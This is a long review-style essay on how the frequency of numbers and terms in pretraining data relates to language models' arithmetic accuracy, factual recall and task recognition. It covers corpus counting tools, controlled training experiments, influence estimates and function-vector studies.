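A suffix array lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. In "7 times 8 is 56, 7 times 9 is 63", the two positions where "7 times" begins are next to each other in the list. The entries for any phrase are always grouped like this, so a program can count them by locating the first and last. It finds each by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues built a 10-terabyte index of RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, in about two days on one large machine. A count then takes less than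 20 milliseconds on average.

Infini-gram is available as a free public service that covers several corpora. According to its guide, *API Endpoint*, these include 383 billion tokens from the Pile, 2.6 trillion from Dolma, and 4.6 trillion for a version of OLMo 2. The Allen Institute for AI assembled Dolma to train OLMo, its family of open models. A researcher can therefore count how often numbers appear in GPT-J's training data, the Pile, or repeat the experiment on a newer model with its own training data.

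Counting numbers takes more care than counting words, because a search for "24" may also match the start of "248". Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, avoided this by searching for each number with a space on both sides. That search misses "24" before a comma or full stop, and they had to assume that such errors affect all numbers about equally. Capital letters and spaces also affect word counts, so Jia, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, searched for several variants of each medical term, with and without capitals and a leading space, and added up the results.

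Pairs of terms are harder to count. The service can count how often two terms occur near each other, by default within 100 tokens, and the user can set any limit from 1 to 1,000. Jia and colleagues used 1,000. That is reasonable for a disease and its symptoms, which may be paragraphs apart, but in arithmetic it would mostly pick up unrelated numbers. A limit nearer ten tokens would be needed to match the five words used by Razeghi and colleagues.

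If either term has more than 50,000 matches, the service also estimates the pair count from a random subset of documents. Users can raise this threshold, but only to 500,000. Every number in the GPT-J experiment occurred millions of times, so every pair count would be an estimate. According to the guide, the estimate can even be zero for two simple words such as "birds" and "oil". The rarest pairs, which make up the bottom tenth, are the most likely to be affected. Exact pair counts still require a pass over the text.

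A random sample of the corpus is usually enough to estimate how often a single number occurs. A number that occurs a million times in the full text will occur about a thousand times in a thousandth of it, so the estimate will have an error of roughly 3% if the occurrences are well spread out.

Indexing all of a recent model's training data takes a lot of computing power and storage. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo 3's training data. This took seven days on 16 machines with 380 processor cores each, and used about 100 terabytes of storage. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a more compact index, which anyone can use through a public website to search 45.6 terabytes of text for exact matches.

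### Using another corpus as a stand-in

When developers keep their training data secret, researchers can count terms in a public corpus instead and hope it resembles the training data. Lovering and colleagues used Dolma this way for twelve models, including GPT-4o. They argued that the supply of natural text online is limited, so large training sets should overlap and have similar distributions.

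One study tested how well models estimate probabilities. In one of its tasks, someone draws a marble from a bag with 17 red marbles and 99 blue ones, and the model has to predict the colour. A well-calibrated model would give red a probability of 17/116. All eight base models were less well calibrated when one of the two numbers was much more frequent than the other in the Dolma corpus, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.71. For most of the chat models, the relation was weaker or reversed. Many chat models favoured the colour with more marbles, which produces a smaller error when the two numbers are far apart, and this may account for some of the reversals.

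Stand-in counts can therefore predict some of a model's behaviour. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a grammar test that varies word frequency, also found this using a general frequency list that did not come from the training set of any base model it tested. All of these models gave lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words.

Finer distinctions between terms require a more accurate stand-in for their training-data counts. Mozafari and colleagues had the real counts, so they could check how well Wikipedia page views matched them. Across 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products, the number of mentions in OLMo 3's training data had an average rank correlation of about 0.76 with page views. Among the 200 least mentioned of each kind, the correlation was only 0.10. Some of this drop is expected because correlations weaken within a narrow range, and the correlation also fell to 0.41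 among the most mentioned. But page views were still almost useless for ranking rare names against each other.

Another large collection of web text should be a better stand-in than page views, but such collections are not interchangeable. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on different corpora with the same recipe. They measured how well each corpus matched a benchmark by

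−Σ Q(w) log P(w),

where Q(w) is the share of word w in the benchmark, P(w) is its share in the corpus, and the sum runs over all the words in the benchmark. The result is lower when the corpus contains plenty of the words that the benchmark uses most. Among their largest models, which they trained on three popular web corpora, this number predicted the order of zero-shot accuracy on all eight benchmarks in the comparison. All the corpora contained nearly every word in the benchmarks, so the differences were in how often they used them. Random samples of the same corpus, on the other hand, gave nearly the same result.

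Sometimes there is a closer substitute. RedPajama is an open reconstruction of the data for the first LLaMA models, which followed the recipe that Meta had published. Jia and colleagues used it to see how well counts alone could diagnose patients in 719 medical exam questions with five options each. They had GPT-4o pick out five findings x₁ to x₅ from each question, such as "double vision", and gave each possible diagnosis d the score

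Σ log(C(d, xᵢ) + 0.001) − (k − 1) log(C(d) + 0.001),

where C(d) is the number of times the diagnosis occurs in the corpus, C(d, xᵢ) is the number of times it occurs near a finding, and k is the number of findings that the patient does have. The second term keeps common diseases from winning just because they are common.

This method got 44.5% right with counts from RedPajama, compared with 47.0% for LLaMA 65B. With counts from Dolma it got 46.7%, slightly more than the 44.1% of OLMo 7B Instruct. These similar scores don't show that the models were doing little more than counting, because the models and the counts often got different questions right. OLMo and the Dolma counts were both correct on 24.8% of the questions, not far above the 20.6% or so expected from two unrelated methods with those scores. The counts came close to the model's average accuracy but were a poor guide to which questions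 it would answer correctly. The performance gap instead tests whether counts predict where a model succeeds.

A stand-in corpus can support a claim about broad groups, for example that a model is less accurate with numbers that are rare on the web. It can't show that a secret training set lacked a particular product, or explain why a model does better on 24 than on 23. Random errors in the counts will put some terms in the wrong tenth and usually make the gap look smaller than it is, so a large gap is more informative than a small one. Counting terms in two or three corpora and checking that the same ones fall in the top and bottom tenths of each would catch the worst errors.

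### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of Razeghi and colleagues' experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. Similar recent studies either don't use counts of numbers in the training data or don't measure few-shot arithmetic.

The nearest substitute for counting terms is to test models on different ranges of numbers, as Shrestha and colleagues did when they raised the numbers in school problems to as much as ten million. Larger numbers are rarer, but they are also longer and harder to calculate with. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which re-evaluates a similar benchmark, measures the size of the numbers in a question by adding up their base-10 logarithms. A question with 24 and 3,718 scores 1.38 + 3.57, or about 4.95. The score is meant to capture both how software splits long numbers into tokens and how rare large numbers are in training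 data, so it can't be used to separate the two effects.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) surveys the newer tests of basic skill with numbers. Number Cookbook has 17 elementary tasks with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation, and NumericBench tests six abilities, including finding and using numbers in ordinary text. Ni lists the distribution of the pre-training data as one of four root causes of errors with numbers. But these benchmarks sort their questions by skill, format or size rather than by how often the numbers occurred in training, so they can't measure how much that distribution contributes to the errors.

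The strongest recent evidence that frequency matters in mathematics concerns the wording of problems. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (*Adam's Law*, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini rephrase school word problems in common and in uncommon words, and kept about 740 pairs that three human annotators judged to have the same meaning. They measured how common a sentence was by the geometric mean of its word frequencies, taken from a public word list. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.54% of the common versions and 63.55% of the uncommon ones, and the gaps for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were similar. The rewording was meant to leave the calculation unchanged, so the models seem to have had more trouble understanding the uncommon versions. Those versions may also have been clumsier, since the instructions asked for "less common, more complex words".

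*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines and similar uses. It divided the numbers in its questions into a common half and a rare half and found no consistent advantage for the common ones. This is weak evidence against Razeghi and colleagues' result, partly because embedding models don't write out answers. The study also inferred each number's frequency from the length of the vector that represents it in the model, which is only a rough guide, and comparing halves will show a smaller difference than comparing the top and bottom tenths.

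In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) recovered the values of numbers from their vectors with almost perfect accuracy in a range of open models. The remaining imprecision explained a large part of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic. If rarer numbers have less precise vectors, that would link frequency to accuracy. But the near-perfect recovery suggests that this could affect only a small share of numbers in recent models.

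Someone could repeat the original experiment with OLMo 3, since the models and their training data are public. Two-digit multiplication would probably be too easy, because at 99% average accuracy the gap can't exceed 10 points. The questions should be hard enough to keep average accuracy between 10% and 90%, perhaps with longer numbers and no written working. All the first numbers should have the same number of digits, so that the rare ones aren't just the longer ones. The experimenter should run each question both with the operation named and with "#", and record the wrong answers, to find out whether common numbers still make the task easier to recognise.

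## Find out whether frequency is the cause

Razeghi and colleagues showed that GPT-J is more accurate with numbers that are common in its training data, the Pile, but wrote that they were "not making a causal claim". If the Pile had contained more 23s, GPT-J might have multiplied by 23 as accurately as by 24, or it might have done no better. They recommended experiments that change the training data. Two earlier studies they cite had done this for simpler skills, and found that frequency affected whether a model memorised a fact or learned the rule for a verb form.

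### Other possible causes of the gap

Common numbers tend to be small or round, so they may be easier to calculate with. One way to control for this is to compare numbers that are about equally easy. GPT-J did over 20 points better on 24 than on 23, and size can't be the reason, since 24 is larger. But 24 is even and has many divisors, which may make its multiples easier, and a single pair of numbers is weak evidence. A regression over all the first numbers could estimate the effect of frequency while holding size and final digit constant, though it wouldn't account for unmeasured kinds of difficulty.

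A better control compares two models trained on different text. The calculation 23 × 18 is the same for both, but 23 could be more common than 24 in one corpus and less common in the other. If ease of calculation explains the gap, both models should do better on 24. If frequency explains it, each model should do better on the number that appears more often in its training text.

Tokenisation could also produce the gap. GPT-J and GPT-3 use byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair into a new token. This can split similar numbers differently. For example, 710 may get its own token while 711 does not (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). In the GPT-J experiment, the first numbers had at most two digits but most of the products had three or four digits, so uneven splitting would mainly have affected the answers.

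Singh and Strouse measured how much the way a number is split can affect accuracy. GPT-3.5 divides long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Writing the number as 8,302,080 makes it group the digits from the right. With eight demonstrations, this change raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

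Numbers with commas might be more familiar from the training data, which would be another frequency effect. To check, Singh and Strouse tried other separators, as in "8#302#080". Such numbers must be very rare in ordinary text, but accuracy was about as high as with commas. Adding extra tokens without changing the grouping did not improve accuracy.

They also found that the number of carries, a natural measure of difficulty for people, made no clear difference to GPT-3.5's accuracy. With the standard grouping, accuracy depended on whether the answer had more digits than either number being added. When it did, accuracy fell to 8.25%, and in nearly all the errors the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. Adjusting for carries would therefore have missed the main source of difficulty.

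An experimenter can rule out uneven splitting of numbers into tokens by using a model with a separate token for every whole number up to 999, such as Llama 3 or OLMo 2, and keeping the answers within that range.

Finally, common numbers may have better internal representations. If frequency improves the representations, this is how frequency affects accuracy, not a competing explanation, and a regression that held representation quality constant would hide a real effect. Repairing a representation without changing the training data is more informative.

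Kadlčík and colleagues could not recover the values of four numbers from their vectors in Llama 3 1B. When they adjusted these vectors to fit the pattern of the other numbers' vectors, the error rate on additions involving the four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. Better representations therefore improve arithmetic, at least slightly. But the four numbers were 0, 4, 977 and 999, and 0 and 4 are surely among the most common numbers in any text, so rarity can't be the only reason for a poor representation.

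| Possible cause | Control | Result that would favour frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Common numbers are easier | Train models on texts in which different numbers are common | Accuracy on a number changes with its frequency |
| Rare numbers take more tokens | Use a model with one token per number | The gap remains |
| Common numbers have better representations | Change a number's frequency and examine its vector, then repair the vectors of rare numbers | Vectors improve with frequency, and repairing them narrows the gap |

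### Changing how often countries appear

The closest experiment to the one Razeghi and colleagues asked for uses countries instead of numbers. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models from scratch and tested them throughout training on sentences such as "By total area, among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is". Brazil is correct, but France appears about three times as often in the training data for OLMo 2. A model that picks the country mentioned more often in training will answer France, and so will a model that always picks the country named first in the sentence.

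To tell these strategies apart, Chan and colleagues tested every pair in both orders and fitted a regression to the model's choices:

P(first country) = σ(a + b log(n₁/n₂) + c log(v₁/v₂)).

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of mentions so far in training, v₁ and v₂ are the areas, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The constant a accounts for any preference for the first or last name. They measured the importance of each term by how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices without it. Testing each term separately matters because mentions and area are correlated (r = 0.62 on log scales), so choosing the better-known country is often right.

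The models had 163 million weights and trained for two passes over about a billion tokens. Most of this was ordinary text, but such a small model can't learn the task from ordinary text alone. Chan and colleagues therefore added sentences that state correct comparisons, in four amounts.

| Share of task sentences | Start of training | Rest of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Follows frequency | Follows position |
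| 0.01% | Follows frequency | Follows position |
| 0.1% | Follows frequency | Follows position, then area from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Follows frequency | Follows area, within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency phase was nearly identical in all four conditions. It peaked at step 200, the first checkpoint, and had faded by step 1,000. The amount of task data determined only what happened after this phase.

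A model trained with 1% task sentences could have memorised the comparisons. Chan and colleagues trained another model, leaving out the task sentences for a fifth of the country pairs, and area became about as important for those pairs as for the others. The model had therefore learned something about each country's size that it could apply to new pairs.

They then kept the task sentences at 0.1% and changed how often each country appeared. In the original mixture, the most common country appeared 6,800 times as often as the least common. They reduced this ratio to 11 by choosing different passages and task sentences. The frequency phase nearly disappeared, and area began to matter earlier and mattered more. The same happened when the models compared countries by the size of their economies.

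For both country tasks, the distribution of mentions in ordinary text mattered most. When the models compared people's birth years, the distribution in the task sentences mattered more, possibly because most of these people rarely appear in ordinary text.

Part of this result follows from the method. When all countries have about the same number of mentions, log(n₁/n₂) is close to zero for every pair and can't predict much, whatever drives the model's choices. A model that favoured France for a reason unrelated to frequency would no longer appear to follow frequency. The measured importance of area could also rise, because mentions no longer account for many of the choices that area predicts. It would help to know whether the models trained on the evened-out text still favoured countries that are common in ordinary text. I would guess they mostly did not, since 200 steps give a model little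 chance to learn more about countries than how often their names occur.

Frequency still had some influence after the first phase. With ordinary mention frequencies, the models remained more accurate late in training when the larger country was also mentioned more often.

### The same phases in larger models

Chan and colleagues looked for the same phases in OLMo 2, using 26 saved versions of each model from different points in pre-training. These models had trained on natural text with no added comparisons. The table gives their accuracy on country area, in percent.

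| OLMo 2 size | Best in first 20 billion tokens | Lowest after that | End of main training stage | Starts to follow area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 66.7 | 44.3 | 60.9 | Never |
| 7 billion | 68.0 | 45.9 | 64.7 | Never |
| 13 billion | 68.2 | 53.4 | 74.4 | After about 1 trillion tokens |
| 32 billion | 61.5 | 54.3 | 84.5 | After about 400 billion tokens |

All four models first chose the more frequent name, then switched to choosing by position. The two smaller models ended with lower accuracy than their early peaks. This drop makes sense because large countries tend to be mentioned more, so choosing the familiar name works better than choosing by position, which is right only half the time.

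The 32-billion-weight model was also tested on the other eight comparisons, which covered American states, universities, films and people. With country area, that made nine comparisons, each with one version for the larger value and one for the smaller. Frequency was the strongest influence at the first checkpoint in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine for the smaller value. The more common name is usually wrong in those nine, so partial knowledge of the task is a poor explanation for the early preference for common names. Some phases were missing in several tests, but the order of the phases was mostly the same.

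The OLMo 2 results are observations of finished training runs, so they can't show that frequency caused the early phase in large models. Every test compared two named things. Chan and colleagues also had to choose different passages to even out the mentions in the small models' data, for example with less about American politics and more about Madagascar. They acknowledge that this change of subject may have affected the results.

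The two experiments also measured different effects. Chan and colleagues found a preference for common names as answers, whereas Razeghi and colleagues found lower accuracy on arithmetic questions that contain rare numbers. A preference for common answers helps whenever the common answer is right, and it needn't make a model worse at comparing two equally rare countries. Chan and colleagues also used no demonstrations, so their experiment doesn't directly test how frequency affects what a model takes from a prompt.

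### How often a task appears

The share of task sentences and the number of mentions of each country are different kinds of frequency, because a country can be common in text that never compares areas, and many comparisons can involve only a few countries. In the small models, the share of task sentences determined whether the model learned to compare areas, and the number of mentions of each country affected what it did before then.

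Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, varied only the frequency of a task. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and inserted examples of two invented tasks. Each example had two tokens from a random set of 100, followed by a one-token answer. One task was to compare the two tokens by their places in a hidden order, and the other was to add them as one adds hours on a clock. The frequency of the examples ranged from about 1,000 per training batch to one every ten batches.

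Larger models learned rarer tasks. They also did well on pairs that Huang and colleagues had kept out of training, so they were not just memorising examples. On the clock task, only the larger models that saw examples more often in training generalised to new pairs.

Huang and colleagues explain this with a simplified linear model. Each task needs several features, and a feature's usefulness in training is

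u = π × λ,

where π is the frequency of the task and λ is how much the feature contributes to it. A network with room for N features keeps the N with the largest u. For example, suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and in both tasks successive features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have u of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, all above the 0.05 of the rare task's best feature. A network with room for four features will learn nothing of the rare task, however long it trains. A fifth place would go to the rare task.

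In a real language model, the competition happens during training. An example of the rare task adjusts the weights slightly, and then many batches of ordinary text adjust them again. In a small model, these later adjustments tend to undo the first one before the next example arrives. Larger models keep more of the first adjustment, so the next example can build on it.

If this is right, the spacing of examples should matter as well as their total number. Huang and colleagues compared one example in every batch with 10 examples every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100. The total was the same each time, but models learned the comparison task less well when the gaps were long, an effect that can't be seen from how often something occurs in a corpus.

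The study covers two artificial tasks and models of at most 4 billion weights, so the thresholds will not apply to large commercial models. It does suggest that a model can't recognise a task from the prompt if it retained nothing about that task from training.

This distinction helps explain GPT-4's results in unusual number bases. Sums in base 8 and base 9 use nearly the same digits, but base 8 is much more common in computing. GPT-4's advantage in base 8 is therefore more likely to reflect how common the task is than how common its terms are. Shift ciphers allow a similar comparison, because some are far more common online than others.

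### Counting pairs of terms

For factual questions, the number of times two terms appear together is more informative than the count of either one. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model has a vector s for Miles Davis and produces a vector o from which it predicts "trumpet". For some relations, one simple formula approximates this step for nearly every subject:

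o ≈ Ws + b,

with the same matrix W and vector b for all musicians. Merullo and colleagues tested the formula by using it to edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model should predict "guitar", and counting how often such edits worked.

The success rate correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training data, and at 0.66 and 0.59 with the counts of subjects and objects alone. Edits worked over 90% of the time once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. It made no difference when in pre-training a model reached its threshold. The smaller OLMo model needed more exposure, as Huang and colleagues' explanation would predict, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

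This supports the idea that frequent facts have better representations. In the final OLMo models, the edits' success rate was on average within about 11 points of accuracy with five demonstrations. But Merullo and colleagues did not change any frequencies, and some relations may be both common and easy to represent. The formula also isn't necessary for recall. With five demonstrations, OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the edits worked only 44% of the time and a star and its constellation had appeared together about 21 times on average.

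They also used these measurements to estimate how often terms occur in training data that a developer keeps secret. They fitted the method to OLMo and tried it on GPT-J, where about 65% of its estimates for answer terms were within a factor of ten of the true count. The method could also be badly wrong. The name Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times, but the method estimated 5,826 with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry.

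In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted the documents that contain both terms of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", for 1,197 facts in 12 languages. After 1.7 trillion tokens of pre-training, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with OLMo 7B's probability of recalling the fact. The correlation was weak after 20 to 40 billion tokens but as strong by 125 billion as it was at 1.7 trillion.

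That correlation describes groups of facts, and predicting whether OLMo will recall an individual fact is much harder. Liu and colleagues chose the best frequency cut-off in each language and predicted that OLMo would recall every fact above it. These predictions were right 60–84% of the time, depending on the language, and 82% of the time in English. But OLMo recalled roughly 80% of the English facts, so guessing that it would recall every one would have been almost as accurate.

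Many of the wrong predictions in other languages were about facts that OLMo recalled despite a low count. Catalan had 384 such facts. Most had frequent English counterparts, and Liu and colleagues conclude that OLMo transferred the knowledge from English. The transfer occurred mainly in relations that involve names, which often look alike in the two languages. A fact's count in one language can therefore understate how often it appeared in the model's training data.

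### How closely outputs follow the counts

If a model relies on counts, the probabilities it assigns should follow them. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, tested this with Pythia models of up to 12 billion weights. They looked for a phrase s in the question and a phrase t of similar meaning in the answer, and estimated from the Pile

P(t | s) = C(s, t) / C(s),

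where C(s, t) is the number of times both occur in the same document and C(s) is the count for s. For example, if "Eiffel Tower" occurred 1,000 times and "Paris" occurred with it 600 times, the estimate would be 0.6. They then measured the rank correlation between these estimates and the model's own probabilities for the same phrases.

| Test | Do the model's probabilities follow the counts? | Change in larger models |
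|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Yes, correlation above 0.35 | Follow more closely |
| Exam questions that need knowledge (MMLU) | Yes, correlation above 0.25 | Follow less closely |
| Exam questions that need reasoning (MMLU) | Generally less | Follow less closely |
| Translation (WMT) | No significant correlation | More phrase pairs that never occur in the Pile |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | No significant correlation | More disagreement with the counts |

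The figures are for short phrases. Even for trivia, a correlation of this size leaves most of the variation in the model's probabilities unexplained.

Wang and colleagues call a low correlation "generalization", which is too generous, because a model that gave random answers would also have a correlation near zero. This seriously weakens the result for the school word problems, since Pythia solved fewer than 5% of them. The result for translation is more convincing because the larger models could translate.

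Translation quality rose with the number of matching phrase pairs in the Pile, but this comparison had one point for each of six languages, from Hungarian with the fewest pairs to French with the most. It shows that Pythia translates better from languages that appear more often in its training data, which is closer to an effect of task frequency than of phrase frequency. Within a translation, common phrase pairs had no significant advantage.

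Wang and colleagues also tried to change the models' behaviour by having GPT-4o rewrite the instructions to resemble the training data either more or less closely. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model answered 28.7% of trivia questions correctly with the more familiar wording and 23.2% with the less familiar wording. On word problems, it scored slightly higher with the less familiar wording, 2.8% against 2.7%, a difference of one or two questions.

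A model's dependence on phrase counts can also change during training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia's answers to trivia questions with predictions from the longest matching word sequences in the training data. The match improved until partway through pre-training, then levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy continued to rise. Nearly nine in ten of these sequences had five tokens or fewer, so the comparison mostly measures how well a model reproduces short phrases. A model can rely less on reproducing short phrases as it trains and still recall common facts better than rare ones.

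### Documents that show a method

Counting terms can't reveal which documents taught a model to do something. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated this for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. The ideal experiment would remove a document from the training data, train the model again and see how its answer changed. Since that is far too expensive, they approximated the result with

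influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

The first term describes how the model's answer depends on the weights θ, and the last describes how training on document x would move them. H⁻¹ adjusts for the shape of the training loss, since some weights are easier to move than others. In a smaller check, Ruis and colleagues removed the highest-scoring documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retrained the model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random.

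They scored 5 million passages from the pre-training data for their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential passages for 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared in the top 500, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million passages. The answers to intermediate steps were usually missing from the top passages too.

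The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations. Passages that influenced a model's answer to one question usually had a similar influence on its answers to other questions of the same type with different numbers. This held in three of the four combinations of model and task, and was clearest for slopes, where the 100 or so most influential passages often included a formula or program for calculating them. For the factual questions, the influential passages mostly differed from one question to the next.

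Ruis and colleagues used very different questions from the GPT-J arithmetic tests, which could explain why the results seem to contradict each other. They chose types of question that the models already answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and the models wrote out their steps. A typical problem was (7 − 4) × 7. GPT-J had to answer multiplication problems such as 23 × 18 immediately, and got most of them wrong. A model can use a general method for problems it solves reliably and still depend on familiar numbers for problems near the limit of its ability.

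The study sampled a small part of the training data, and its method leaves out many of the model's weights. The numbers in the questions were small and common, so the study could not have detected worse performance on rare ones.

### Tasks that depend most on frequency

Term frequency should matter most when each question needs its own stored fact. Learning the capital of France doesn't help a model name the capital of Chad, so it has to learn each fact separately, and common facts appear more often in its training data. When one method works for many questions, training on any of them helps with the rest, so term frequency should matter less. The evidence mostly fits this prediction.

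| What the model has to do | Dependence on term frequency |
|---|---|
| Recall a specific fact | Strong, especially on how often the two terms appear together |
| Give a product immediately | Strong in GPT-J, though the cause is untested |
| Choose between two names | Strong early in training, weaker once the model learns the comparison |
| Answer specialised exam questions | Moderate, and lower in larger models |
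| Translate | Little on particular phrases, more on the amount of text in the language |
| Solve simple mathematics in steps | Little sign of it, but only with common numbers |

For two of these tasks, comparing names and recalling facts, researchers have changed the training data and found that frequency had an effect. The comparison experiment used only small models, and the evidence on facts comes from earlier work that Razeghi and colleagues cite. For the other tasks, common terms could have some advantage other than their frequency.

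Arithmetic's place in this table can vary with the model and the calculation. Kadlčík and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, without demonstrations, got only 0.24% of additions wrong with numbers below 500. The accuracy gap between common and rare first numbers therefore can't exceed 2.4 points, so frequency can hardly matter for that task any more. Harder calculations could still show a large gap, particularly when the model has to answer immediately. If it writes out 23 × 18 as 20 × 18 plus 3 × 18, it can use products that are easier and probably more familiar. An experimenter could test whether this reduces the gap by measuring it on the same products with and without written working.

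## Look inside the model for the recognised task

If demonstrations identify a task, the model should form some internal representation of that task before it answers. Researchers who have the model's weights can look for this representation and check whether the model uses it, by copying it into the model's activations on a prompt with no demonstrations.

### Hidden states and attention heads

GPT-J and the other models in these experiments are transformers, which process text in layers. For every token in the prompt, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called a hidden state, and each layer adds to it:

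new hidden state = old hidden state + a₁ + … + a_J + m.

Each a is the output of an attention head, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The last term, m, comes from a block of neurons that works on one token at a time. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final hidden state, so demonstrations can affect the answer only through attention heads. GPT-J has 448 of them, 16 in each of its 28 layers.

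A head may attend to the demonstrations without affecting the answer, so researchers test parts of the model by interfering with them. In ablation, they remove a part's contribution, usually by replacing its output with the average of its outputs over many prompts. If accuracy drops, the model was relying on that part. In patching, they save some of the model's internal activity on one prompt and insert it while the model processes another. If the answer changes to suit the first prompt, the saved activity carried the relevant information.

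### Task vectors and function vectors

In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which the model should continue with "Yellow". They first replaced "Corn" with a dummy word, "Plum", and saved the hidden state of the last arrow after an intermediate layer. This hidden state, which they call a task vector, contains nothing about corn because of the dummy word. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the saved vector. The remaining layers had to produce "Yellow" from the word and the vector alone.

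If S is the set of demonstrations, x the new input and T the model, the hypothesis is that

T(S, x) = f(x; θ(S)),

where θ(S) is the task vector and f is the rest of the computation, which no longer has access to the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues tested this on 18 tasks, including translation, plurals, antonyms and capital cities, with seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion weights. Patching in the vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy of an ordinary few-shot prompt. With neither demonstrations nor a vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

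The vector can override the demonstrations in a prompt. When the demonstrations picked the last item of a list and the vector came from prompts about the first item, the model gave the first item 78% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that deliver this information. They shuffled the answers in a few-shot prompt, so that the demonstrations no longer showed the task. Then they replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts, and measured

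effect = P(right answer, head replaced) − P(right answer, head left alone).

In GPT-J, a task's function vector is the sum of the average outputs on that task of ten attention heads, chosen because they had the largest average effect across many tasks. This vector was added to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks.

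| Model | Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No demonstrations | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | No demonstrations | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled answers | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so at 57.5% the vector recovers a little over half of what the demonstrations achieve. The starting scores are low partly because the prompts without demonstrations had no instruction either. For example, a prompt containing only the word "happy" doesn't indicate that the task is to give its opposite.

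The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never continued 'The word "x" means' with an antonym, but with the antonym vector it did so 55.2% of the time.

As *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains, a task vector is a whole hidden state, while a function vector contains only the output of selected heads. The selection seems to matter, because GPT-J scored only 9.5% without demonstrations when Todd and colleagues added the average of the whole hidden state instead. Hendel and colleagues replaced the hidden state rather than adding to it, which may be why their simpler method worked.

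### What the vectors say about recognition

With the function vector for capitals, GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with "you think of Amsterdam". A vector that summarises how a few other countries pair with their capitals can hardly contain the name Amsterdam, so the model must have learned it in pre-training. The vector specifies what to do with the country. Todd and colleagues also found that vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers rather than earlier ones, which suggests that the layers in between carry out the task.

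This is good evidence for task recognition, but it depends on the choice of tasks. Hendel and colleagues call the formation of the vector a "learning algorithm", and their equation would also hold if θ(S) encoded a rule that the model had just learned from the examples. Recognition is the better explanation for their tasks because a handful of word pairs is not enough to learn French vocabulary. A test of learning would need labels without a fixed meaning. For example, one could extract a vector from prompts in which 1 stands for praise, insert it into a prompt with only a new review, and check whether the model outputs 1.

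The vectors also work much better for some tasks than for others. Without demonstrations, the function vector for capitals gave 83.2% accuracy, compared with only 19.7% for past tenses. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if its accuracy is close to the few-shot prompt's and above the zero-shot prompt's. The past-tense vector would clearly not meet that standard.

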